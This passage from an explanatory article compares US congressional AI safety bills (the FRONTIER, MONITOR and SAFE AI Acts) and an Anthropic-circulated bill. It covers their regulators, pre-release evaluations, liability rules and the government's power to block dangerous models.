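Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Johnson told reporters that an earlier House task force's proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by technological change. Members of Congress have nevertheless put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the accord gives anyone outside the company that power.

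The proposals differ in how much they would require before a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which is close to what Pascal wants.

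Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028.
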